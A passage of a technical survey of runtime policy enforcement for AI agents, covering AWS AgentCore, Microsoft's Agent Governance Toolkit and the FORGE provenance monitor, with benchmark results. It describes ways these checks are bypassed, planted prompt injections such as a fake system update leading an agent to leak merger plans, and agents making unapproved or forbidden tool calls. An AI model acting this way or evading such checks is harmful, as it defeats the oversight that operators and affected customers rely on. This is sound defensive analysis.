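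Some failures block the action. The gateway rejects a request that lacks a session number if the engine contains rules about earlier events. If an administrator adds or changes one of these rules, open sessions end with an error, and the manager has to approve the refund again in a new session. It is unclear what happens if the gateway lacks the AWS account permission it needs to link events in a session. AWS says that enforcement of these rules then "fails", which could mean that the gateway blocks the refund or that it skips the approval rule. The retailer can find out by removing the permission on a test gateway and requesting a 900-dollar refund.

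## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a policy engine installed with the agent

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit usually runs inside the agent's program, whereas AgentCore's gateway is a server that the program has to call. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reported its release in April 2026 as open-source software for five programming languages. A developer installs it as a library alongside the agent framework. The retailer's security team can keep the refund limit in a separate file and lower it from 500 to 300 dollars without editing the program. But the program loads that file, runs the check and acts on the result, so the application code still enforces the rules even though it doesn't contain them.

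### How the toolkit intercepts a tool call

Agent frameworks let developers insert their own code at certain points, such as just before a tool runs. The toolkit attaches its check at these points, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. In the retailer's case, the model proposes the 900-dollar refund and the framework turns the proposal into a function call. Before running the function, the framework passes the call to the toolkit's policy engine, Agent OS. The engine finds that the rules don't allow the refund, and the toolkit's code blocks the function. All of this happens in one process, a running program with its own memory.

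Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a loan assistant with tools for checking credit scores, looking up rates and approving small loans. The developer's list of allowed tools leaves out loan approval, so the toolkit should block the assistant if it tries to approve a loan.

The engine accepts rules in YAML, a text format common in configuration files, and also in Rego and Cedar, the languages of Open Policy Agent and AgentCore. A team that already writes Rego for its servers therefore doesn't need to learn a new language. Writing for Microsoft, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, shows how a program submits an action. Simplified, the code looks like this:

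```
context = (
    agent:    "analyst-1"
    policies: read only
              at most 100 calls per minute
              two approvals for "delete_*", within 30 minutes
)
execute("delete_user_record", user 12345, context)
```

The program writes the agent's name and the list of policies into each request. The engine keeps nothing between requests, so it is easy to run many copies. But if a bug drops the approval rule from the list, the engine decides without that rule. The example also doesn't show whether two approvals would override the read-only rule, so a developer would have to test that.

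The asterisk makes the approval rule apply to every tool whose name begins with "delete_". If another developer registers a deletion tool as "purge_record", the rule doesn't match it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this among the ways to bypass the rules and recommends a strict mode that denies by default.

Strict mode matters even more when the rules are missing. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the engine allows every action if nobody has loaded any rules. A developer who installs the toolkit but forgets the rule files could see the status "governed" on the dashboard while the agent pays the 900 dollars. But if the engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, it blocks the action. An operator who tests only for broken rules would conclude that the system fails closed and overlook the more dangerous case, in which no rules are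 loaded. Microsoft provides commands that show which rules the engine has loaded.

### What the Agent Control Specification standardises

Each framework has its own points for inserting checks, so a company that uses several frameworks may have to write the same rule several times. In June 2026 Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format meant to prevent this. General engines such as OPA can decide on a request, but they don't define when an agent's program should ask, which facts it should send or how it should apply the answer. As Microsoft explains, ACS covers these steps with a file called a manifest, which connects rules to eight points in an agent's run:

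- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when a user's message arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final reply goes out

At each point, the program that runs the agent (the host) passes ACS a snapshot of the current situation. ACS puts the snapshot into a standard form, adds evidence such as classifier results, and queries the policy engine. The verdict is "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate", and the host applies it. In Microsoft's example, a rule forbids an email agent from writing to outside recipients. A Python program and a Node program load the same manifest, and both get a "deny" verdict.

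The check on the final reply could catch attacks in the agent's written answer, where Palumbo and colleagues' monitor let them through. The retailer could use it to look for promises of large refunds. Comparing numbers can't identify every such promise, so the rule would probably need a classifier, which will still miss some.

A standard manifest makes rules portable, but the host program still supplies the facts. Microsoft writes that the snapshot must contain all the session information a rule needs, including whether an approval exists. If the host program wrongly records that a manager approved the refund, the engine will allow the refund regardless of the programming language used. ACS also specifies that a failed evaluation blocks the action, but this offers no protection if the program never requests an evaluation.

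The manifest in Microsoft's example uses a beta version of the specification, 0.3.1. Microsoft plans to make ACS the policy language of the toolkit's next version.

### Where the enforcement boundary lies

Waxell and PolicyLayer, which sell competing products, both say the toolkit's check runs inside the agent's own process. Microsoft's *Architecture* supports their description. It places the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, and adds that every Python agent framework has the same boundary.

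As with OPA used as a library, code in the same process can therefore interfere with the check, so the check is not independent of the agent. Microsoft's threat model covers four boundaries, between an agent and people, other agents, tools, and the systems used to publish and deploy software, but it includes no boundary between the policy engine and the program that contains it. In Anderson's terms, the whole program is part of the trusted computing base.

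Some of the toolkit's vocabulary suggests stronger separation than it provides. It has a "kernel" and four "rings", named after the privilege levels a processor uses to protect an operating system. Each agent's trust score, from 0 to 1000, determines its ring. In mosiddi's comparison, a blocked agent is like an ordinary program trying to read the kernel's memory, which the processor itself would prevent. Microsoft acknowledges in its architecture document that the toolkit's kernel is a metaphor, and states in its limitations document that the toolkit does not provide hardware isolation.

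By default, an agent with a score of 900 or more enters the highest ring, where it can modify policies. Agents raise their scores by completing tasks and obeying the rules, so an agent could eventually gain the power to change the rules that govern it. This conflicts with the six agencies' advice that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Operators can change the ring settings, and a retailer that wants a tamper-proof refund rule would need to do so.

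For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent and its toolkit in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. The container limits the damage a compromised agent can do to the machine and to other agents, but it doesn't protect the toolkit's check from the agent, because both are in the same container. It also won't stop a 900-dollar refund if the payment key is in the container and the network allows the connection.

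### One refund under two arrangements

Suppose the retailer first installs the toolkit as a library. The agent's program contains the model's instructions, the policy engine, the refund function and the key for the payment service. When the model proposes the 900-dollar refund, the program submits it to the engine, receives a denial and doesn't call the refund function. Nothing outside the program checks the refund, and the payment service would accept it if the program sent it.

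Suppose the retailer moves the engine and the payment key to a separate service. The agent's program can only send this service a request. The service looks for an approval in the managers' system, finds none and refuses the request. For a 200-dollar refund, the service makes the payment itself, using the amount it checked. The table compares the two arrangements under different faults, assuming that the separate service has the right rules and fails closed.

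| Fault | Library in the agent's process | Separate service that alone holds the payment key |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's message misleads the model into proposing 900 dollars | blocked | blocked |
| The program checks 90 dollars but pays 900 | paid | 90 dollars paid, because the service pays what it checked |
| The program wrongly reports that a manager approved | paid | blocked, because the service looks up the approval |
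| A nightly job calls the payment service without a check | paid | blocked, because the job has no key |
| The agent's developer forgets to load the rules | paid | blocked, because the service loads its own rules |
| An attacker takes control of the agent's program | paid | blocked, but the attacker can request any refund that the rules allow |

The library protects against a misled model just as well as the service does, but it doesn't protect against any of the other faults in the table. The service has weaknesses too. Its operator could load the wrong rules, an attacker could take over the service, and an outage would stop all refunds.

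Moving the engine to another process is not enough by itself. Mosiddi suggests running the toolkit as a sidecar next to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But under Microsoft's instructions for this setup, developers must configure the agent's tool-call pipeline to query the sidecar before each action. An attacker who controlled that pipeline could no longer edit the engine or its rules directly, but could skip the query and spend money with any payment key the pipeline holds.

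Approval requirements have the same weakness when the agent's program decides whether to ask for approval. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, Microsoft's 2026 threat report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the system that the review is supposed to check often decides whether to request it.

The retailer could build the separate service from the toolkit's parts. Microsoft describes a layer that sits between an agent and its tool servers and checks every call. However, the toolkit doesn't manage credentials, so the retailer itself would have to move the payment key.

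### What Microsoft says the toolkit does not cover

Because the toolkit evaluates each action separately, a harmful combination of permitted actions can pass the check even when the host program works correctly. In an example from Microsoft's limitations document, the rules allow an agent to read a customer database and to post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could post the customer list in a public channel without breaking either rule. An agent could also find a confidential personnel document through a permitted search and summarise it in a permitted message. Microsoft is working on rules for whole sequences of actions. Until they exist, an operator can limit where messages go, or block text that matches known patterns, such as account numbers.

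An agent can also keep credentials it no longer needs. For example, it may receive an email token for one task and still hold it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can use the token to get into the email account. The toolkit neither tracks nor revokes such tokens.

Dynamic Permissions, a newer Microsoft product announced in October, deals with this problem from outside the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), it gives an agent only the authority that an approved task needs and withdraws that authority when the task ends. The agent can't get authority that its user lacks, and important actions can require human approval. Dynamic Permissions is a separate product and isn't installed with the toolkit.

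Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what the toolkit logs. The April post on tool calls includes execution outcomes, but according to the limitations document, the logs record attempts and decisions without verifying what happened afterwards. An auditor should assume the narrower version, as with OPA's decision log. Each log entry depends on the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. But a program that controls the whole log could write a new chain, so Microsoft recommends sending a copy to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

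### Microsoft's speed and violation figures

Microsoft reports that 99 percent of policy evaluations take less than 0.1 milliseconds. This covers only comparing an action with the rules, which Microsoft considers the full overhead for a single agent in one process. When agents in different places exchange messages through the toolkit, each exchange takes another 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for checking signatures and for network traffic.

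Microsoft also compared rules in a prompt with rules that the toolkit enforces. In an internal test, it gave agents 60 prompts: 45 attacks and 15 legitimate requests. With the safety rules only in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67 percent. Microsoft describes this as more than one in four attacks succeeding, which is consistent with 12 of 45. With the toolkit enforcing the rules, Microsoft reports a rate of 0.00 percent. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* reports that both rates come from the same scenarios and argues that the result should settle whether such enforcement is worthwhile.

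The architecture document says the test had 30 scenarios, a different number, and warns against treating the results as universal guarantees. Eight violations in 30 would also be 26.67 percent, so the percentage is consistent with either test size. Microsoft's post doesn't name the model either, and a different model might follow the prompt more or less reliably.

Rules in a prompt failed often enough in this test to suggest that they are a poor safeguard. The second figure is harder to interpret. If a rule forbids deleting files and the engine checks every call to the deletion tool, the engine will block every such call, however the attacker words the message. The zero rate therefore confirms that the engine works and that someone wrote a rule for each violation in the test, but not that the list of violations is complete. The agent that posts the customer list on Slack breaks no rule, so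 it would count as a success in a test that counts broken rules.

Microsoft chose the 45 attacks to match the "Agentic Top 10", a list of risks from the security organisation OWASP, so they are not a random sample of what an attacker might try. A real attacker can look for whatever the list leaves out, and a larger test of the same kind would have the same limitation. Even with a random sample of 45 attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 6 percent.

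The violation rate also doesn't measure how often the toolkit blocks legitimate requests. A toolkit that blocked every call would score 0.00 percent too, so a buyer also needs to know how many of the 15 legitimate requests went through.

### Where a library is enough

The library's speed advantage over a separate service matters mainly for programs that make thousands of checked calls without calling a model in between. Microsoft points out that the library's check takes little time compared with a model call. A separate service's check does too, since Microsoft puts a network round trip at 1 to 10 milliseconds.

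Ease of adoption is a stronger argument. Someone has to run a separate service, and it offers full protection only once every tool has moved behind it. A developer can add the library to an existing agent with a few lines of code, and it works without a network connection. The toolkit has adapters for more than 20 frameworks. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration for another framework, in which a rule can also guide the agent instead of blocking it. Microsoft argues that people tend not to adopt optional security. A retailer that would otherwise rely on a prompt gains a lot from a check it can install in an afternoon. Like Arcjet's guard function, the library can also check functions that run entirely inside the agent's program.

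The library suits an agent that has a few fixed tools and developers the company trusts. The main danger in that case is that the model misreads a policy or follows a planted instruction. Palumbo and colleagues found many such mistakes in ordinary customer service, and a library could catch them if it checked the same calls against the same rules.

This assumption fails more easily when the agent can run code that the model writes. If that code runs in the same process as the check, a misled model can interfere with the check even if the application has no bug. The retailer should run that code outside that process, without access to the toolkit or the payment key. Plug-ins from outside developers need the same treatment, because a plug-in in the agent's process is as trusted as the check.

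The toolkit was also still a public preview in April 2026, when Microsoft warned that its features could change before general release. The architecture document now covers version 4.0.0, but Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an undated assessment based partly on that version's release notes, still treats the toolkit as a preview. After each upgrade of the toolkit or the agent framework, the retailer should send the 900-dollar refund again on a test system, because a framework change could leave the check installed but never called.

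## FORGE: rules that depend on what happened earlier in a run

Whether an email is safe to send can depend on what the agent read earlier in the run. Suppose the retailer's agent writes to a supplier about a late delivery. If it has read only the order, the email is routine. If it has also opened a confidential file of purchase prices and a supplier's document containing a planted instruction, the email may leak those prices. The tool and recipient are the same in both runs, so a rule can distinguish them only by using what happened earlier, and Microsoft's toolkit misses such cases.

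Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, can check for earlier tool calls in the same session. FORGE (Formal Runtime Guarantee Enforcement), the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues tested in customer service, records which earlier events may have influenced each action, including events in other agents. Security researchers call such a record provenance.

### The event graph

FORGE stores a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an edge leads from an event to any later event that may depend on it. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it. FORGE treats a message from the model as depending on every message in the history the model received, since an observer can't tell which ones the model used.

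An ordinary log shows only the order of events. Suppose one agent reads a hostile web page at 10:00, and a second agent, which never sees the page, sends an invoice at 10:01. The log lists the page before the invoice, but no path connects them in the graph. FORGE can therefore block emails that the page may have influenced and still let the invoice go out. If the first agent had sent the second a summary of the page, the summary would connect the page to the invoice in the graph.

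The graph is much coarser within one conversation. Once an agent has read the hostile page, all its later messages depend on that page, including those about unrelated orders.

### Deriving a denial fact by fact

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. The line `A :- B, C.` means that A holds if both B and C hold. One of the requirements in the paper forbids sending information to an outside recipient if untrusted input influenced the message and it carries sensitive data. In simplified Datalog:

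```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

In the supplier example, FORGE starts with six facts:

```
UntrustedInput(document)
SensitiveInput(prices)
DependsOn(message, document)
DependsOn(message, prices)
DependsOn(email, message)
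ExternalSend(email)
```

Here "message" is the model's output that proposes the email. The engine applies the rules until it can derive nothing new.

| Derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tainted(document) | The document is untrusted input |
| HasSecret(prices) | The price file is sensitive input |
| Tainted(message) | The message depends on the document |
| HasSecret(message) | The message depends on the price file |
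| Tainted(email) | The email depends on the message |
| HasSecret(email) | The email depends on the message |
| Deny(email) | The email goes outside, is tainted and may carry a secret |

If the agent had never opened the price file, the engine could not derive HasSecret for the email, and this rule would not deny it. HasSecret means only that the email may contain the prices, so if the agent had opened the file, the rule would also deny an email containing only "thank you".

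Two of the rules refer to themselves, so a label passes along a chain of any length. Cedar can't express such rules. OPA's Rego has built-in functions for searching graphs but doesn't let authors define recursive rules. Datalog allows recursion and always reaches an answer, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts. A company can check Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancy before using them, although these checks can miss problems in recursive policies.

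### Requiring an approval in the history

An approval can also be an event in the graph. For the retailer, the rule might look like this:

```
ApprovalInHistory(a) :- DependsOn(a, x), ManagerApproval(x).
ApprovalInHistory(a) :- DependsOn(a, x), ApprovalInHistory(x).

Deny(a) :- RefundAbove500(a), not ApprovalInHistory(a).
```

If the manager never answers, the refund stays blocked. An approval the manager gave to a different agent doesn't unblock it unless a path leads from that approval to this refund.

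Palumbo and colleagues use a rule of this form in a case study with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. They split one assistant into four agents, one each for its owner's private life, manager, project team and clients. When a client asks about an unreleased product, the rule blocks any project data from reaching the client until a vice president's approval is in the history.

An unnecessary edge can make an approval rule too permissive, because it can connect an action to an approval that had nothing to do with it. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra edges as the safe kind of error because they may cause stronger blocking, which is true of the rule against leaks. Each message depends on the whole conversation, so an approval of one refund would also be in the history of every later refund in the same chat. The approval rule therefore has to compare the order and the amount as well.

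The paper's own rules are loose in this respect. The vice president's approval counts if the approval tool's result contains the word "approved", so a result of "not approved" would also count. In the airline policy for the customer service test, a passenger's confirmation can come from anywhere in the history and doesn't have to be about the reservation the agent is about to change.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

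When the agent tries to send the email, FORGE goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the message in which the model proposed the email.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event in that message's history.
3. It collects facts about the action, such as the tool and the recipient.
4. It verifies the credentials that came with the request and adds the user's identity and roles.
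5. It adds the facts from the event graph.
6. The engine applies the rules.
7. If the engine derives "Deny", FORGE blocks the email and returns a reason. If it derives only "Allow", FORGE releases the email. If it derives neither, the deployment's default applies.

The engine has to wait because one service records events and another makes the decisions. If the engine decided too early, it might not yet have the record that the agent had read the supplier's document. FORGE numbers its updates to the graph, and each request includes the number of the update that the engine must have reached before answering.

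A denial can also include instructions for the agent's next step. FORGE's developers publish their software through SASY Labs, whose *How Enforcement Works* describes an agent that tries to cancel a flight reservation without looking it up. The engine denies the call and returns a message telling the agent to look up the details first. The agent does so and repeats the same call, which the engine now allows because the lookup showed that the passenger has insurance.

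The steps in the paper don't cover what happens if the engine never answers. SASY Labs' *Enforce Policy on Claude Code* does cover this for one product, a plug-in for Claude Code. The plug-in blocks the tool call if it can't reach the local service that runs the check, unless the operator has set it to fail open.

### What the guarantee assumes

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the rules derive a denial for it, provided that there is complete mediation and faithful observation. Faithful observation means that the facts the engine receives correctly describe the events, their dependencies, the actions and the identities that the rules use.

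A monitor that intercepts every email can still allow a leak if its record of the past is wrong. This can happen in several ways:

- **A missing edge.** If a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't record the messages they produce separately, the engine may decide from an incomplete graph. The connection can also disappear when one program writes data to a file and another reads it, a problem that a system called Tether addresses.
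- **A wrong label.** In the paper's leak experiment, a file's location determines whether it counts as untrusted. If somebody saved the supplier's document in a folder of internal reports, the engine would never derive "Tainted".
- **A misread sentence.** Some airline rules depend on what the passenger said, such as the reason for cancelling. Software has to extract that fact from ordinary language, and in one test it failed to recognise the passenger's wording.

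Datalog will derive the same answer from the same facts every time, including when the facts are wrong.

### What still runs inside the agent's program

FORGE's policy engine runs separately from the agent, but the code that intercepts actions runs inside the agent. FORGE wraps the functions that carry out tool calls in several agent frameworks, including LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and Langroid. It also wraps two common Python libraries that send web requests. Each wrapper holds the call, requests a verdict from the monitor and continues only if the verdict allows it.

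SASY Labs' *Securing AI agents* connects this method to aspect-oriented programming, in which developers write a check once and a tool inserts it wherever it belongs, so they don't have to remember to add an if-statement in each place. Putting a monitor into the program it controls is also an old idea. In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) enforced rules by modifying a program's compiled code before it ran.

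The model's decisions are outside the trusted computing base, but much of the application is inside it.

| Component | Where it runs | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Usually a separate service | Propose any action, which the wrappers still check |
| Wrappers and the framework's tool-calling code | The agent's program | Run a tool without a check, or leave an event out of the history |
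| Tool functions, plug-ins and other application code | The agent's program | Open a direct network connection or replace the wrappers |
| Event graph and policy engine | Separate services | Falsify the history or the verdict |

SASY Labs argues that FORGE's correctness depends only on its own components. This is a fair description when the model has been misled, but not when an attacker takes over the application and replaces the wrappers, a weakness Microsoft's toolkit shares. Palumbo and colleagues also make no guarantee about connections that bypass the wrapped functions.

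FORGE protects against false identities better than against false histories. The policy engine itself verifies the user's certificate, login token or key, so the application can't impersonate a manager just by sending a manager's name. FORGE has no comparable check on the edges in the graph, so even if the monitor alone held the payment key, a compromised program could still send it a refund request with a false history.

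According to SASY Labs, version 0.5.1 of its Python package, from October 2026, leaves checks on web requests off by default. If the package can't attach to an installed framework, it gives a warning and skips that framework, unless the developer has made attachment mandatory. A retailer that missed the warning would be running a policy engine that its agent never consults.

Developers can also call the engine manually. In SASY Labs' *Quick Start* example, the application requests a decision and enforces it with an if-statement, as with Arcjet's guard function. An application that does this must also report the earlier events behind each call, or rules that depend on those events won't work.

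### Stopping a leak

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against an instruction planted in a company's files. They gave an agent tools to list files, read them and send email, and asked it to summarise another company's conflicts of interest. The document about that company contained a fake system update claiming that the head of security had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor.

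The agent sent the plans in 5 of 5 trials when a warning in its prompt was the only safeguard, and in 0 of 5 trials under each of three FORGE configurations. The agent also completed a harmless task, emailing a colleague a summary of an internal report, in every trial. A scenario took 5.3 seconds on average without FORGE and 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with it, partly because the agent made more model calls after a denial.

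Only one of the three configurations used the agent's history. The other two followed a military scheme from the 1970s, in which the agent may read files only up to its own clearance level and may email only people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. Those rules depend on the agent's clearance and the arguments of the current call, so Cedar could express them too.

The third configuration used the rule against combining untrusted input with secrets, and it blocked all six emails that the agent tried to send to outsiders. The experiment couldn't show how often this rule would block legitimate emails to outsiders, because the harmless email went to a colleague and involved no untrusted document. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and all the attack trials repeated one scenario.

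### Forty missing approvals

MALADE is a research system in which five agents assess whether a type of drug causes or prevents a medical condition. One agent looks up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Palumbo and colleagues required this agent to get approval first and to work for a user with permission to access the data. They ran three medical questions five times each with GPT-4.1.

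Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests over the 15 trials and did not comply fully in any trial. With FORGE, no unapproved request got through, and the agents still answered all 15 questions correctly. Average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds per trial, and average cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

FORGE also blocked 40 requests. The lookup agent needed a new approval for each session, and it typically tried the request before asking for one. It then read the denial, called the approval tool and tried again. So the agents complied because each denial included instructions, and they had not learned to ask first.

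The "supervisor" in this test was a software tool, and the denial message included an instruction to keep calling it until it approved. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can recover from a denial. With a human manager, the same instruction would lead to the many repeated requests that wear approvers down.

### Customer service

The customer service experiment is the largest test with recent models. Palumbo and colleagues used all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a public benchmark. Each of the three models tried every task four times with FORGE and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The written policy stayed in the prompt in both conditions, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer.

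| Model | Airline, without FORGE | Airline, with FORGE | Retail, without FORGE | Retail, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average success | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

GPT-5.2 benefited most. Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE, but it rarely tried anything the rules forbade in the airline tasks, so most of that difference is probably due to chance.

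FORGE denied 93 tool calls in the airline trials and 153 in the retail trials. The denied calls included 42 attempts to cancel ineligible flights, 22 to add checked bags the passenger had not requested, and 24 to send refunds to the wrong payment method. The agents usually recovered after a denial, completing 52 of the 68 affected airline trials and 108 of the 131 affected retail trials.

The benchmark mainly compares the final state of the database with the expected one, so an agent can break a rule and still succeed. Palumbo and colleagues checked the retail trials run without FORGE and found 32 product lookups before the customer had logged in, across 17 trials. Thirteen of those trials still got full marks. The success rates could therefore understate FORGE's benefit.

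The FORGE policy was also incomplete. The written rules allow only one tool call at a time, but nobody translated that rule into Datalog. The airline agents broke the rule in about a third of the turns that used tools, both with and without FORGE.

FORGE added little delay here. The average airline trial took 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 without it, and the retail average hardly changed. Average cost rose by less than 4 percent. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's program.

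### How much useful work the rules block

The downside of history-based rules is easier to see in AgentDojo, a benchmark with a larger set of attacks. Its tasks cover banking, travel, office work and Slack, and its attacks plant instructions in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues ran each defence five times over 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. The table shows the results when the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

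| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| Model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE with labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE with rules for individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

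The policy with labels on the whole context comes from FIDES, another research system. It forbids any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. This stops nearly every attack, but it also stops most of the agent's work, because an assistant can't take such actions after opening an email.

The researchers' own policy checks where each argument came from. If a user asks the agent to pay an account the user has named, the payment can go ahead even after the agent has read an untrusted page. The rules verify that the user asked for this kind of action and that the destination comes from the user's request or another trusted source.

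Sometimes the user describes the target without naming it, for example by asking the agent to delete the largest file. The agent then has to get the name from a tool's list, which also names every other file. The engine therefore works out the largest file itself and compares it with the agent's choice. But after deleting that file, the agent could request the list again and delete the new largest file, so the researchers added a rule that denies the deletion if any list in the history has a different largest file.

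The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the argument rules as under the FIDES policy, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE. It finished only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE denied something. Selecting the allowed tools in advance lowered that rate by only about 10 points and stopped most attacks, so it may suit a low-risk assistant better. However, it can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, for example to send a payment to the wrong account.

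The benchmark counted 43 of 4,745 attacks (0.9 percent) as successful, but only 10 took effect, all through the agent's unchecked final reply. In the other 33, the benchmark counted the attempt even though FORGE blocked the attacker's tool calls.

The argument rules also let through three hotel bookings when the program did not repeat the user's request. The user had asked for a highly rated hotel below a certain price, and the attacker asked for the most expensive one on the same dates. The rules did not compare prices or ratings, so the booking looked legitimate.

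The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the attacks were a standard set not designed to get around FORGE's rules. A newer model might resist more of the attacks without help and recover from more denials, so FORGE would add less protection but also interfere less with the agent's work. An attacker who knew the rules might look for more gaps like the hotel booking.

### Security scans before a code push

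In an appendix, Palumbo and colleagues use the event graph to control a coding agent in Copilot Chat, Microsoft's programming assistant for the VS Code editor. The agent can push code to a shared repository only if security scans have passed after every recent edit. One scan looks for security flaws in the code and another looks for passwords and keys. A third applies only to edits that change which outside packages the program uses.

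In one FORGE example, a user asks for a search function. The agent writes one with a flaw that would let visitors run database commands through the search box, and its tests pass because none checks for this. When the agent tries to push the code, the engine finds that no scan has run since the last edit and denies the call. The agent then runs the scan, which reports the flaw, and fixes the code. The engine allows the push after new scans pass.

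FORGE's rule requires each edit to be in the history of a passing scan. A rule that looked for a passing scan anywhere in the run would accept one from before the agent wrote the flawed code. A second rule blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes have no passing scan, so that the agent finds problems earlier.

But a dependency in the graph doesn't prove that the scan examined the edit. The printed rule treats any passing scan as covering all the edits before it in the conversation, and doesn't check which files the agent asked the scanner to examine. If the scanner accepts a folder as an argument, scanning an empty folder would satisfy the rule. The rule should compare the scanned files with the edited ones.

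Recognising a push is also difficult. The engine in the example identified the push by the words "git push" in the command, so it could miss a push made by a script that the agent wrote and ran under another name. Palumbo and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and did not measure how often the rules catch flaws or delay good code.

### Checking translated rules

The guarantee covers the Datalog rules, but a company usually starts from a written policy. The researchers wrote the customer service rules by hand, and each of the two policies needed several dozen. A language model can draft the rules, as in AgentCore, but the draft may not mean the same thing as the written policy. Palumbo and colleagues check for coverage, which means that every relevant requirement has at least one corresponding rule, and faithfulness, which means that the written policy justifies each rule.

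Their translation process has four checks:

- Software splits the policy into numbered requirements and confirms that each has a rule and each rule has a requirement.
- A model that sees only the Datalog describes each rule in plain language and then compares its description with the original requirement. It can't copy the original meaning because it hasn't read it yet.
- Software compares the rules with recorded runs, to find rules that never apply because they use the wrong name for a tool or a speaker.
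- A model judges each recorded action against the written policy. The developers revise the rules until they agree with the judge, or until someone decides that the judge was wrong.

The researchers translated the airline policy five times using recordings of ten tasks, then tested each translation five times on each of three other tasks. Two translations succeeded in all 15 trials, as the hand-written rules did, and the worst succeeded in 10. Together, the five translations succeeded in 67 of 75 trials, although every one had agreed with the judge on all the recorded actions.

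Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations. The written policy requires an approved reason, such as illness, only if the passenger relies on travel insurance. Some translations required one for every cancellation, or required the passenger's latest message to confirm it. The recordings couldn't reveal the mistake because the judge marked all three cancellation attempts in them as violations. A rule that denied every cancellation would have matched those verdicts just as well.

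The judge and the translator also used the same underlying model, so both may misinterpret a requirement in the same way and still agree. Because no person independently wrote down the correct decisions, agreement shows only that the rules match the model's interpretation of the policy.

A test by the developers found translations that allowed actions they should have blocked. SASY Labs' *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* describes a passenger who has a business-class reservation that can be cancelled, but asks to cancel a basic-economy one that can't. In nine of ten translations, the permission for the first reservation also applied to the second. The hand-written rules scored 1.00 over 25 trials, while the two groups of translations averaged 0.78 and 0.84. The agent should refuse the request in all five tasks, so rules that denied everything would also have scored 1.00.

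Benchmark task 43 caused most of the problems in both tests, but the correct outcome differs between them. In the paper, the failures are blocked cancellations, while SASY Labs counts a refusal as correct, so the two sets of scores can't be combined.

SASY Labs' *Translate a Policy* describes an experimental translator that also produces a table of test scenarios. A manager can review the table without reading Datalog, but the review covers only the scenarios listed. The airline results suggest including both requests the rules should deny and requests they should allow, such as a cancellation by a business-class passenger who gives no reason.

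## Tether: checking what a shell command does before its effects are kept

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are lines of text sent to a computer's command line. A tool call for a refund shows what the tool will do because it contains the order number and the amount, but the text of a shell command often doesn't show important parts of what the command will do. FORGE's rule for code pushes, for example, could miss a push hidden in a script.

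*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a command for removing old build files and then recompiling a program. The word "clean" refers to instructions stored in a file in the project. Those instructions may delete a folder that the next step recreates in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another. A policy engine that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases.

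Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. When a language model reviewed the commands from the conversation alone, harm still occurred in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless ones. When the model also received a report of what the command had done in a sandbox, these figures fell to 7.8 and 1.0 percent. The main benefit was that the model blocked far fewer harmless commands.

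In that system, Caper, a model still makes the decision. Tether observes effects in a similar way but leaves the decision to fixed rules.

### Running the command on a copy

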